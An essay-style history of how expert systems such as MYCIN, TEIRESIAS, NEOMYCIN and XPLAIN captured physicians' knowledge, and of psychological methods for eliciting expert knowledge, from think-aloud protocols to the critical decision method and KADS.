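The WHY command began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and that the team realised doctors would find it useful in English. The answers accurately described what the program was doing, although the rules usually left out the medical reasons behind them. They were not evidence that a specialist would have reasoned the same way. Scott and colleagues thought it enough for the program to use similar knowledge to the expert and reach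 similar answers, even if it did not imitate human reasoning.

### Getting rules from physicians

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* calls it "totally useless" to ask the physicians, Cohen and Axline, to tell the team everything they knew, because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. Discussing particular cases worked better, as Klein later found with firefighters. The team went through difficult cases with the physicians, encouraged them to justify their questions and decisions, and wrote down individual inferences as rules. Shortliffe quickly put the rules from each meeting into a working program so the physicians could see the consequences of what they had said.

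A knowledge engineer interviews an expert and writes the resulting knowledge into a program. *Knowledge Engineering* describes the cycle that the MYCIN team followed. The expert proposed a new rule or a change to an existing one, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that the program's advice on them had not become worse. If it had, they discussed the problem and revised the rule. Otherwise, the expert ran new cases until the program gave advice the expert objected to, and the cycle began again. They stopped when the expert had run a substantial number of new cases without objecting to the advice.

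In an example from 1974, a user enters a rule that a Gram-negative rod is probably *Bacteroides* if it grows without oxygen, came from the blood and seems to have entered the body through the gut. The program prompts for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then prints its own wording of the rule, with a certainty factor of 0.9, for the user to approve.

Some experts struggled to put a number on a new rule until they had compared it with similar ones, and sometimes they needed to understand how the program would use it. The team had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others.

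PUFF, a later program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, showed how fast the method could be. Its builders replaced MYCIN's infection rules with rules from a lung specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. They worked through 100 cases with the specialist, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when the rules so far led logically to a wrong diagnosis. In under 50 hours of the specialist's time they arrived at 55 rules, which Feigenbaum says no medical textbook recorded. On 150 held-out cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist's diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity had to match.

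Feigenbaum concluded from this kind of work that much of experts' knowledge is private because they are unable to share it, not because they are unwilling. An expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and Feigenbaum thought this explained why doctoral students and hospital interns learn through something like an apprenticeship. Polanyi would have agreed with most of this, but Feigenbaum was more optimistic. He believed that a second person, or sometimes the expert alone, could uncover private knowledge by painstakingly analysing many specific problems.

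PUFF and MYCIN give him some support, since working through cases produced useful rules that the experts had not listed when asked. But neither system shows that all of an expert's knowledge comes out this way. The cycle ends when the expert stops objecting, and experts can object only to mistakes that come up in the cases they try, which may never include anything as rare as Meehl's broken leg.

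### The bottleneck and TEIRESIAS

People came to call the difficulty of getting knowledge into these programs the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Feigenbaum's 1977 paper describes the acquisition of specialist knowledge as "the bottleneck problem", but the observation was older. *Knowledge Engineering* traces it to DENDRAL and cites a 1970 paper by Buchanan and colleagues. At first, DENDRAL's programmers wrote even simple facts, such as the atomic weight of carbon, into the program's code, and had to edit the code whenever they met a new element. MYCIN's builders kept the medical knowledge separate from the code, which helped, but less than they had hoped. Communication between the expert and the program was still very slow.

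One response was to get the rules without asking an expert. Feigenbaum's group wrote META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules from the spectra of known molecules. It recreated rules that chemists had given the group and found new ones that a chemistry journal published. But this method needed a large collection of examples with known answers, which many fields did not have.

Randall Davis, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to let the expert work without a knowledge engineer. His program TEIRESIAS helped an expert find the source of a mistake in MYCIN's advice and correct the rules directly. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives a complete example. MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of a blood infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing.

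TEIRESIAS started from the wrong answer and displayed Rule 184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because MYCIN had not identified the organism's category. The expert approved the rule but said MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have done so and marked the condition that had stopped each one. The expert replied that both rules were correct and neither should have applied. This meant a rule was missing, so TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would apply to this patient.

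The expert typed the new rule in English. It assigned Enterobacteriaceae a certainty of 0.8 if the patient had a primary bacteraemia (a blood infection with no evident source elsewhere) and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. The expert corrected TEIRESIAS's first interpretation of the rule. The program then reported that similar rules usually included where the organism had entered the body, and it offered to add the gut, the entry point in this patient. The expert agreed. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, all three mistakes were gone. With the category established, Rule 184 no longer suggested *Pseudomonas*, and another rule could identify the two missing bacteria.

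Davis argued that experts find it much easier to explain what a program missed in a particular case than to answer "What should I know about the patient?" His example was easier than most real corrections, though. He had created the mistake by deleting one rule from a working system, and the program's log lists Davis, a computer scientist, as the author of the new rule. TEIRESIAS supplied the condition about the gut as a guess, and he acknowledged that such guesses might be too narrow. The infectious disease specialists on the project never routinely used the whole program. Davis also noted that the method requires an expert who can state the missing rule precisely, so it is less useful for knowledge that stays tacit even when the gap is obvious.

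TEIRESIAS also prompted users for the reason behind each new rule, because MYCIN's experts had occasionally been astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense. The reason entered in the example describes the mistake the rule corrected but gives no medical explanation.

### Ten cases of meningitis

The team had already tested MYCIN's advice on blood infections twice. Specialists approved of about 75% of it each time, short of the 90% the team had wanted. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it did not adequately assess how sick the patient was. Nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored.

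In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems by mixing MYCIN's prescriptions with those of doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from the records of a county hospital. The cases included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

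Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. In the table, the first two ratings count as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
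|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five infectious disease faculty | 34 to 50 each (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. With ten cases, this is good evidence that its advice was comparable to the specialists' but weak evidence that it was better. Neither MYCIN nor the county hospital's doctors missed a treatable organism, but MYCIN recommended fewer drugs. In six of the ten cases, the doctors gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

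The evaluators often disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected penicillin alone. Any two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time on average. About 54% of all ratings were favourable, so evaluators voting at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 received between three and five favourable votes out of eight, which left no two-thirds majority either way. An analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that neither a few odd cases nor differences in the evaluators' strictness explained much of the disagreement.

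That analysis also scored the evaluators' own prescriptions, using the other evaluators' ratings of the same treatments. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage because they could look at the ten prescriptions before settling on their own. Even so, the 90% the team had wanted was probably unrealistic for anyone.

The study measured the quality of MYCIN's treatments mainly by whether specialists, who disagreed among themselves, approved of them. *The Problem of Evaluation* states that the team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong. None of the human prescribers had worked on MYCIN, so the study did not measure how closely the program matched the physicians who had supplied its rules. An exact copy of one of those physicians might have scored lower than a program that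 combined several experts' views.

The design could not test process fidelity, because the evaluators saw the drugs and doses but not the reasoning. A prescriber could have misidentified the organism and still correctly chosen penicillin. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to rules that reflected how experienced clinicians interpret findings, such as recognizing a week of headaches as a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis. That is plausible, but testing it would have required specialists to examine the rules MYCIN used in each case. The prescribers also worked from summaries written by somebody else, so the study could not show whether MYCIN would have asked about an important fact the summary left out.

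## What MYCIN's rules left out, 1979 to 1993

William Clancey, a computer scientist on the MYCIN team, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He expected the rules to make good teaching material because experts had supplied them and MYCIN's prescriptions had compared well with those of specialists.

*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes how a GUIDON session worked. The program presented a patient from a library of over 100 cases, and the student requested further information and proposed organisms that might be responsible. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's for the same patient. In one sample session, the student asks why it matters that a patient with meningitis has been burned. GUIDON replies that MYCIN will use the burn to conclude that *Pseudomonas* might be present, and cites Rule 578. The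 reply is accurate but does not explain how burns are related to *Pseudomonas*.

MYCIN had no record of the connection between severe burns and Gram-negative bacteria, so a specialist had to write a note for GUIDON explaining that a severe burn is sterile at first, that these bacteria dominate the wound by the third day, and that they have invaded the tissue underneath by the fifth. GUIDON could print the note, but MYCIN could not use it to reach a conclusion.

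Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, recalls being surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. They could show which rule needed a fact, but not why the rule was correct or why the program used it at that point. He based this conclusion on a study of the rules and did not measure what students learned.

### The tetracycline rule

One rule had puzzled Clancey since he joined the project in 1975: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay that April about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. He understood every word but didn't know why the rule was right.

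The reason is a chain of causes:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
4. People regard dark teeth as an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule contains only the first and last steps. The omission makes no difference for most children, because the steps in between are the same every time. Experts seem to skip these steps too. Physicians whom the team asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

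But suppose a six-year-old has an infection that will probably kill her, and tetracycline is the only available drug that would work. A doctor who knows the chain can see that the rule exists to prevent dark teeth, which are much better than death, and would prescribe the drug anyway. A program that has only the rule would reject the drug because the patient is under 8.

A programmer could add this exception, but, as with Meehl's broken leg, every other exception would need its own entry. Knowing the chain also helps with drugs the rule does not mention. If a new antibiotic settled in growing bones the same way, a doctor who knew the chain would hesitate to give it to a young child, but a rule that names tetracycline would not apply.

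Clancey's other example is a real outbreak. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, is common in California's San Joaquin Valley, and doctors normally suspect it in people who have been there. Then unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, and cases appeared among people who had not visited the valley. Experts could make sense of these cases because they knew that travel mattered only as a way of being exposed to the fungus.

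### What the order of conditions hid

Rule 543, which Clancey called the steroids rule, has four conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

MYCIN checked the conditions in the order the rule's author had written them, and tried to settle each one before going on to the next, although the order makes no logical difference. It therefore established that the patient had meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then went on to particular bacteria. This is a sensible plan, and 40 rules began with the same three conditions, but the plan was not written down anywhere in MYCIN. If an editor had moved the steroids condition to the top,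 the rule would still have been true, but MYCIN would have looked into steroids before establishing that the patient had meningitis.

In Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, one condition requires the patient to be at least 17, and the next requires the patient to be an alcoholic. That order stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank. But MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which depended only on when people had entered them, so a question about alcoholism might come before one about steroids for no medical reason. Neither a student nor a new programmer could tell from the rules which orderings were deliberate.

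The second condition concealed a principle about evidence. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) explains that a rule of this kind applied only when the laboratory had not seen any organisms. When it had seen some, a companion rule applied and gave the circumstantial evidence less weight. Forty pairs of MYCIN's rules followed this principle, but none stated it.

In rules based on causes, even the certainty factors combined how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism with how important it was to consider that organism when choosing treatment, so a reader who sees 0.4 beside *E. coli* cannot separate the two.

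Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support is the reason a rule is correct, in this case that steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Structure is the classification that connects one rule with others. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the three bacteria in Rule 543 are all Gram-negative rods. MYCIN did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for what to consider next, such as looking for anything that would make unusual causes more likely, which would lead a doctor to ask about steroids.

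### Making the strategy explicit

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN. Records of experts working through the same cases as MYCIN indicated that the program did not organise or use its knowledge as the experts did. It used the same data and some of the same concepts, but searched exhaustively, while the experts concentrated on a few possibilities. Clancey and Letsinger give no figures for this comparison, but together with the meningitis evaluation, it suggests that MYCIN could match specialists' prescriptions without reasoning as they did.

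NEOMYCIN had separate rules for strategy, called meta-rules, which did not mention any particular disease. When two possible diagnoses differed in some feature, such as where in the body the disease occurs or how long it lasts, one meta-rule directed the program to ask a question that would tell them apart. The medical facts were stored elsewhere, in a classification of diseases and their features.

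In a sample consultation, a four-year-old boy has a headache, a stiff neck and double vision, and has had abnormal neurological signs for 13 days. NEOMYCIN's list of possible causes grows to include chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place. The meta-rule therefore leads to a question about whether he has signs of damage to one particular part of the brain, and the answer is no. Later the program has to determine whether he has leukaemia. As an expert might, it first prompts the user to say whether the boy is a compromised host, because a "no" would rule out leukaemia and several other conditions at once.

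In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN's results were comparable to MYCIN's and it asked fewer questions. But the version in the sample consultation generally had only one or two rules for each possible diagnosis, so it demonstrated the design more than it tested it.

NEOMYCIN still lacked support. In the same consultation, the user answers no when asked whether the boy has ever been to an area where *Coccidioides* is common. The rules for that fungus then fail, so the program could have missed the Bay Area patients too. Clancey and Letsinger also acknowledged that they did not yet understand how urgency, cost and human values enter into diagnosis. A doctor has to weigh all three when deciding whether to break the tetracycline rule.

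### Keeping the reasons by generating the program from them

William Swartout, at MIT, found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Too much digitalis is poisonous, so the program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to it, such as those with high blood calcium. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout gives an example in which the program asked about calcium and the user typed "why?" The program printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

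Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe, which works even if the cook doesn't know why it includes baking powder. The programmers needed to know why calcium mattered when they wrote the program, but the program could run without that information, so they left it out.

His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It worked from two bodies of knowledge that people had supplied. The domain model contained medical facts, such as that low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each cause parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. The domain principles were general methods. One was to check for any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug, and to reduce the dose if that finding is present.

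XPLAIN searched the model for findings that fitted this principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote an instruction for each, and saved the facts behind each match. When a user typed "why?" at the question about potassium, the system could now explain that low potassium has the same dangerous effect as digitalis, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

Writing out the reasons also exposed a medical mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another source of sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports that myxedema did not fit the principle because its effects did not add to those of the other sensitivities in the required way. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The program should have accounted for the disease when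 calculating how fast the drug leaves the body. Both approaches call for less digitalis, so comparing the old program's doses with an expert's might not have revealed the mistake.

XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the old program, but people still had to supply the facts, principles and numerical constants. The system could therefore justify reducing the dose for high calcium, but it couldn't justify multiplying the dose by 0.8 instead of some other number.

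The program also could not indicate how much it mattered to follow a recommendation exactly. Swartout imagined it advising a doctor at 11 p.m. to wait three hours and then give 0.25 mg, which would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and a sensible doctor would give the dose earlier. Swartout suggested that the program indicate when such a change would be harmless.

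XPLAIN finished writing the advice program before any doctor used it. XPLAIN could explain an instruction using the reasons it had saved, but the finished program could not use those reasons to make an exception. A doctor who read the explanation could make one, so XPLAIN is most useful to a qualified checker, meaning someone who can tell without the system's help whether its judgment on a case is sound.

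### Changing rules without their authors

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. One reason is that a rule can be complicated even when the idea behind it is simple. Rule 500, for example, uses the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid to infer the type of meningitis. It divides the protein level into five ranges and, for each range, lists certainty factors for up to four types of infection.

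An expert explained to Clancey that a protein level below 40 suggested a viral infection, and a level above 100 suggested a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous infection. More generally, a low level suggested a short-term illness and a high level a severe or long-lasting one, because infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein. A new physician would need to know this before changing any of the numbers, but the table does not contain it.

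The meanings of terms had also changed. In MYCIN's rules, "significance" at first meant one thing and later two: that there was evidence of an infection, and that a laboratory culture was not contaminated. Rule writers could add a rule that affected "significance" without deciding which they meant, and MYCIN would still give the right advice. But anyone who later wanted to change only one meaning would have to work out which rules depended on it. Clancey called this problem concept broadening.

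To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to "unravel" their rules, and he had to draw diagrams to reconstruct MYCIN's overall plan. This is evidence from one project, with no measurement of how long an outsider would have taken. But Clancey was on the team and could still question the authors. If they had left, a newcomer could have kept running MYCIN but would have struggled to tell which changes were safe. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that this difficulty affects programs in general.

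### Clancey's second thoughts

Clancey first described his work as moving knowledge from one place to another, an idea reflected in the title of his 1979 dissertation, *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue*. By 1993 he had rejected that idea. He compared knowledge engineers, as the team had once imagined them, to priests who receive the word from experts above, add nothing to it, and pass it down as commandments.

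In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The team had chosen the categories, invented concepts and worked out causal explanations rather than simply collecting rules, so the knowledge base was a model the team had built.

Clancey also changed his mind about support, which he had thought of as an objective record of why a rule was correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should explain what was wrong with the previous version of the model when people used it. Many justifications are possible, and which ones matter depends on the circumstances. TEIRESIAS had recorded a reason of roughly this kind when the user explained a new rule by describing the mistake it corrected. Clancey had also once hoped that better-organised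 rules would prevent concept broadening, but he now thought it was an unavoidable part of changing a model. He still believed the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up.

This is a good argument that experts don't have a complete set of reasons for an interviewer to copy. The physicians' hesitant answers had already suggested this. The reasons people do give may also be false. For example, medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by remembering that bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it still helps people remember the association.

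Even so, a reason can be worth recording if nobody had it in mind when they wrote the rule. Researchers can check whether tetracycline darkens children's teeth without knowing what any physician was thinking. If it does, that fact helps a doctor decide when to break the rule. It is harder to show that a reason reconstructed afterwards describes how the expert actually judges, as process fidelity requires. One test, possible only while the expert is available, is to present new cases in which the reason and the bare rule lead to different answers, such as the six-year-old with the deadly infection. If the expert would prescribe tetracycline for her, the reason predicts the expert's judgment better than the rule does, whether or not the expert could have stated it beforehand.

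Clancey's 1993 proposals depend on people as well. He wanted the users and experts in a field to own and maintain a knowledge base together. He also wrote that, if he could start again, he would have medical students look for new patients on whom MYCIN failed and explain the failures. Both proposals assume that somebody can recognise a failure, so they offer little help to an organisation whose last expert is about to leave.

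## Why interviews fell short, and better ways of asking, 1977 to 2015

MYCIN's physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, and nobody could be sure that the reasons they did give had guided their judgment. Psychologists had already found the same problem in much simpler choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best-quality pair of nylon stockings from four pairs. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

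Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having people read a woman's application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts between readers, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They could then compare each fact's real effect on the readers' ratings with the effect the readers reported.

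The readers accurately reported how the facts had affected their ratings of her intelligence (their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects), but not how the facts had affected their liking for her (−0.31). Other women, who never saw the application, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports and were about as accurate, so the readers seemed to know no more about their own judgments than an outsider could have guessed.

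These results are weaker than they look. Each correlation rests on only five facts, and a later reanalysis of the same data found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better if someone interrupted them mid-judgment. Still, the comparison with outsiders suggests a useful way to check any interview. If a well-read newcomer would give the same reasons as the expert, the interviewer may have collected the textbook theory of the job instead of the expert's own way of doing it.

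### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the interviewers had asked the wrong kind of question. They argued that people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. People who think aloud while solving a problem only have to voice those thoughts, but if they must explain a choice afterwards, they may have nothing in memory that answers the question and so have to infer an answer.

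One worry was that thinking aloud would change how people thought. In a 1973 experiment cited by Ericsson and Simon, Karpf showed people pairs of letters that differed in features such as size, colour and border, and had them work out which feature marked the correct letter. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved about as many problems. Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, later pooled 94 such comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants and found almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03).

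Those studies show that thinking aloud is harmless, but not that the reports are true. An experiment on card sorting offers better evidence that they are. People stated a rule for sorting each card before placing it, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where their rule implied. But the experimenters had asked for a simple rule, and an expert's judgment may not rest on anything so easy to state.

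Asking experts to explain their judgments is riskier than asking them to say what they are thinking. In a study that Ericsson and Simon describe, clinical psychologists judged two series of cases, and some had to explain their judgments during the second. Those who explained took two or three times as long. A weighted formula fitted to their judgments of one series also predicted their judgments of the other less well than such a formula did for psychologists who worked in silence. Explaining had apparently changed how much weight they gave the cues, so an interviewer who asked for explanations would not have recorded their usual policy.

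Ericsson and Simon approved of asking people afterwards to recall a specific occasion, as when researchers asked returning wartime pilots to describe a moment when they had felt badly disoriented. They objected to general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?", which invite people to theorise.

Their account also explains why experts are hard to interview. With practice, the steps of a task become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, much as a compiled computer program runs without showing its intermediate results. A novice can often report steps that an expert no longer notices. Thinking aloud therefore works best on the parts of a job that still take the expert some thought.

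### The argument that experts have no rules to give

Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls chairing a British workshop on expert systems in the early 1980s, where eminent psychologists told enthusiastic computer scientists that modelling human expertise was unlikely to work. He credits Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of computer chess, and his brother Stuart with the clearest statement of the case. Their 1986 book *Mind over Machine* describes five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Its argument against expert systems runs roughly as follows:

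1. Beginners follow rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at a set speed.
2. Experts have stopped following rules. They see that a situation resembles ones they have met before and do what worked then, as a practised driver changes gear by feel.
3. Experts who have to state their rules can therefore only fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.
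4. A program that runs those rules will never perform like an expert.

The claim about beginners fits skills that people learn from instructors and manuals, but not every skill, since children learn to speak before anyone teaches them grammar. The argument can still apply to most of the experts companies wanted to copy, because they had formal training.

There is good evidence that experts mostly recognise what to do, as Klein's fire commanders did, and Ericsson and Simon's theory of automatic steps predicts this too. But a rule can describe what people do even if they are not following it. A formula described how Polanyi's cyclists rode, though they had never heard of it, and a weighted sum predicted the judgments of clinicians who said they looked for patterns. So others may be able to find rules that fit an expert's judgments even if the expert has none in mind.

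Some experts can state more than beginners' rules. PUFF's lung specialist supplied rules that were in no textbook. Doyle (1984), in *Expert Systems Without Computers*, describes two experts who documented their own knowledge so thoroughly before a 1980 workshop that several teams of programmers built working prototypes from it in a couple of days. Doyle thought they were unusual mainly in their motivation. The Dreyfuses' claim that experts can state only beginners' rules is much more plausible for experts who are asked for their rules in general than for experts who correct a program's mistakes on particular cases.

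MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis had compared well with those of specialists, so rules can evidently produce expert answers on some tasks even if experts do not think in rules. The Dreyfuses were therefore wrong about outcome agreement, at least on limited tasks. They had a stronger case about process fidelity, and a lack of it is most likely to show on unfamiliar cases. Doyle warned that an expert system might work perfectly on one case and fail on a closely related one, and that success on a few dozen tests was no reason to trust it on others.

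### Asking for differences

Researchers responded to these problems by changing the questions. One method was the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s to study how people see others in their lives. In the 1980s John Boose, at Boeing, built a program that used it to interview experts.

Suppose an engineer who repairs pumps is about to retire. The interviewer lists 12 past breakdowns, picks three and asks how two of them are similar to each other but different from the third. The engineer replies that two came on slowly and the other was sudden. "Slow or sudden" becomes one row of a grid, and the engineer rates all 12 breakdowns on it from 1 to 5. The interviewer then repeats the question with new sets of three to add more rows.

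A program can then use the pattern of ratings to generate further questions. If every slow breakdown also involved a worn bearing, it can propose that as a rule and prompt the engineer to say whether it always holds. If two breakdowns have identical ratings but needed different repairs, the grid lacks some distinction that the engineer uses, and the program can prompt the engineer to name it.

Grids are good at drawing out distinctions that experts make but don't think to mention. They are less suited to finding out what an expert does first, or why. They also miss distinctions that matter only in a rare kind of breakdown, unless someone has put that kind of breakdown on the list.

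### Going back over one incident

Klein's team developed the critical decision method from the questions they had asked firefighters. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* dates it to 1988 and credits his colleagues Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco as co-developers. An interviewer takes an expert through one real, non-routine event several times, asking for more detail each time. According to *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a guide to such methods, this yields the procedures the expert followed and the reasons for them.

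Researchers used the method to find out how neonatal nurses recognised sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, so early. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) applied it to another disease of premature babies, necrotizing enterocolitis. This infection kills part of the bowel, and 20% to 40% of affected babies died of it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

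Militello interviewed 14 nurses with at least five years in neonatal intensive care and five with one to three years, for one and a half to two hours each. An invented incident shows how such an interview proceeds:

- **Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which the nurse suspected the disease and was right. The nurse recalls a baby whose belly had grown slightly during an evening shift.
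- **Building a timeline.** They put the events in order and mark each point at which the nurse's view of the baby changed. At six o'clock she was curious about the baby's girth. At eight she was worried, and at nine she called a doctor.
- **Probing each point.** The interviewer asks what she noticed, what she thought it meant and what she expected next. She says that at six she checked the chart for a harmless explanation. At eight the baby was paler and had stopped breathing for a few seconds several times.
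- **Changing the facts.** The interviewer asks what she would have done if the baby's colour had stayed normal, or what a new nurse might have missed.

In her published procedure, Militello put less weight on invented changes and asked instead for real incidents in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease or had missed it. These incidents matter because a sign that appears in every true case is of little use if it is just as common in healthy babies.

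The interviews produced 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed. Two coders independently classified a sample of them, a job that researchers have since begun to give to language models. They agreed well on which cues were present (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well on what the nurses had done (0.50). Militello combined the results into a guide:

| What the nurse notices | What the nurse does |
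|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing girth or traces of blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more signs |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Usually tells a doctor or senior nurse, so that they can stop feeds and examine the baby |
| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls a doctor immediately |

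Militello compared what the nurses knew with nursing textbooks. The textbooks listed most of the signs, but often didn't separate early ones from late ones, and they included little about the rest of the baby. The nurses added an order for the signs, combinations of them, and a habit of looking for innocent explanations. This is evidence that the method elicits knowledge the books lack, but it does not show that the guide is complete. Militello also did not test whether the guide would detect the disease in new patients.

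She was also surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggested that two years of nursing may be long enough to learn these strategies. If so, the interviews captured what competent nurses know, and any further skill the most experienced nurses had may have stayed tacit.

The critical decision method is one form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the cues, judgments and decisions behind a task as well as its visible steps. In another common form, an analyst interviews several experts separately, asking each one first for the steps, then for the alternatives at every decision and how to choose between them. The experts correct the resulting description, which may go through several drafts.

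### Starting from a model of the task

In the 1980s, a European research project centred on the University of Amsterdam took up a lesson that Clancey had drawn from MYCIN. Its method, KADS, treated a knowledge base as a model that the knowledge engineer builds, not as a set of rules extracted from an expert's head. Gaines later made the related point that people speak of expertise as a substance that an expert has, when often the only evidence for it is that the expert performs well.

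KADS separates facts about the field, the types of inference the task needs, and the order in which to carry out those inferences. To build a system for diagnosing cars, the engineer would start with a general model of diagnosis from a library: take a complaint, propose possible faults, predict what else each fault would cause, and check. The same model can be used for diagnosing patients. The engineer can also use it to work out what to ask the mechanic, because every fault needs at least one predicted effect. If the mechanic has listed a flat battery as a fault but has not mentioned dim headlights or any other effect, the engineer can see that an effect is missing.

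This makes interviews more systematic, and it records some of the strategy and structure that MYCIN's rules left implicit. But the engineer may make the expert's reasoning fit the model. A mechanic who recognises a fault by its sound may never propose and eliminate alternatives, but will still answer questions about how to do so. The finished system might then diagnose cars very well by a method the mechanic doesn't use.

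### Ripple-down rules

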